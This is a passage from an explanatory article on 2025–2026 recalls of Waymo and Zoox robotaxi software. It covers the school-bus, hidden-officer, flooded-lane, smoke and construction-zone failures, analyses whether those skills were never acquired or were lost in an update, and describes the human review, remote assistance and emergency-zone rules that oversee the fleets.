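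Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after the correction was installed.

The correction may still have had an effect, because the period after it was almost a year long. If there had been 10 incidents in the three months before the correction and 15 in the twelve months after, most would have come after it, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than half. But the cars were supposed to stop passing school buses altogether, and they did not. A complaint quoted by Transport Topics describes a car that drove on while a student was still in the road.

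### Hidden officers, water and smoke

The second November recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo completed the software fix on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

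As with the pedestrian behind the parked van, only earlier camera frames show the hidden officer's signal. The software needs to retain the signal and detect when it no longer applies, or the car could wait long after the officer has left.

In spring, Waymo's cars had trouble with flooded roads. On faster roads, they might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An empty car had driven into such a lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, as NHTSA noted when it acknowledged the recall. These measures kept the cars away from floods but did not improve how they responded to one.

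Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*). The cause could be a lack of smoky scenes in training, which more data would help fix, or a limit of the sensors themselves, which only different sensors or slower driving would help with.

### Lost, outdated or never acquired

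Outdated knowledge is an unlikely explanation for these cases, because cones, flashing bus lights and a raised hand meant the same in November as they had when the cars first went into service. A map can go out of date when a road crew closes a ramp, but the signs and cones were there for the cars to detect.

It is harder to tell whether the cars never had a skill or lost it in an update. The table lists the more likely explanation for each failure.

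| Failure | Most likely explanation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Construction zones, spring | Never acquired | Whether the cars missed the zones or gave other hazards priority |
| Closed lanes, autumn | Never acquired | Whether an update after June undid part of the fix |
| Police traffic break | Never acquired | Whether the car recognised the police vehicles |
| School buses | Never acquired: the car stopped correctly, but another rule overrode this | Why violations continued after the correction |
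| Hidden officer | Never acquired | How long the software kept the signal in memory |
| Flooded lanes | Never acquired | Whether the car misjudged the depth or chose the wrong response |
| Smoke (Zoox) | Never acquired, or beyond the sensors | Which of the two |

"Never acquired" covers two rather different faults here. In the school-bus cases, the software had the right rule but gave it too little weight. That fault may also explain why the taxis entered construction zones. The June filing attributes those entries to wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both, and the form's separate field for the cause is blank. If wrong priorities were the cause, training on more pictures of cones would not have helped much.

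Waymo could find out whether its software lost skills by running older versions on the sensor recordings from October and November. If the June version would have stayed out of those lanes, a later update caused the problem, and engineers could restore the older behaviour. If the June version would have entered them too, engineers would have no better behaviour to restore from it.

### The people who remain

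Waymo's filing for the June recall names two groups that review failures. A Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April, nine days after the first car entered a construction zone and one day after five more did. It met again the day after the seven entries in May. Both times, the committee restricted freeway driving before engineers had finished a fix, as the restriction was the fastest protection available. A Safety Board then asked for more information on 1 June and decided on the recall a week later.

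Remote assistants help individual cars. The June measures included "more Remote Assistance capability" for a car that enters a freeway construction zone, so this help begins after the car has made the mistake. A remote assistant could hardly prevent such a mistake at freeway speed. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 29 metres a second, so it would go about 290 metres if the assistant took ten seconds to answer and understand the camera pictures. Someone in the driver's seat would already have been watching the road.

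The Washington Times (2026) reports that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as it neared a lane merge. Remote help is better suited to a car that has already stopped and needs to move again.

The June filing doesn't disclose the number of remote assistants, the limits on what they may do, or whether their answers become training data, as operators' corrections do for some robot arms. The number of assistants matters because one problem can affect many cars at once. Suppose each of 4,488 taxis needs five minutes of help a day, or 374 hours in total. If requests arrived evenly, about 16 assistants on duty at all times could handle them. But if a storm or a large closure stops 100 taxis at once, most of them will have to wait.

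Waymo says it also continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who, unlike remote staff, can take over immediately.

People outside the company also intervene. During the traffic break, a highway patrol officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down. Sierra Daily News reports that under Californian rules from April 2026, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if they are already inside. The same rules set new standards for remote staff. A zone order reaches the operator as a message, so the cars don't have to infer from their cameras that a street is closed. This is one way to deal with a rule that changes while the road looks the same, as in the bus-lane example.

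In ordinary driving, the taxis work without any signal from a human driver. They also have no supervisor in the car, although remote staff can help and managers can take the whole fleet off the freeway. But they still need people to review incidents afterward, write updates, correct the maps and decide where the cars may go.
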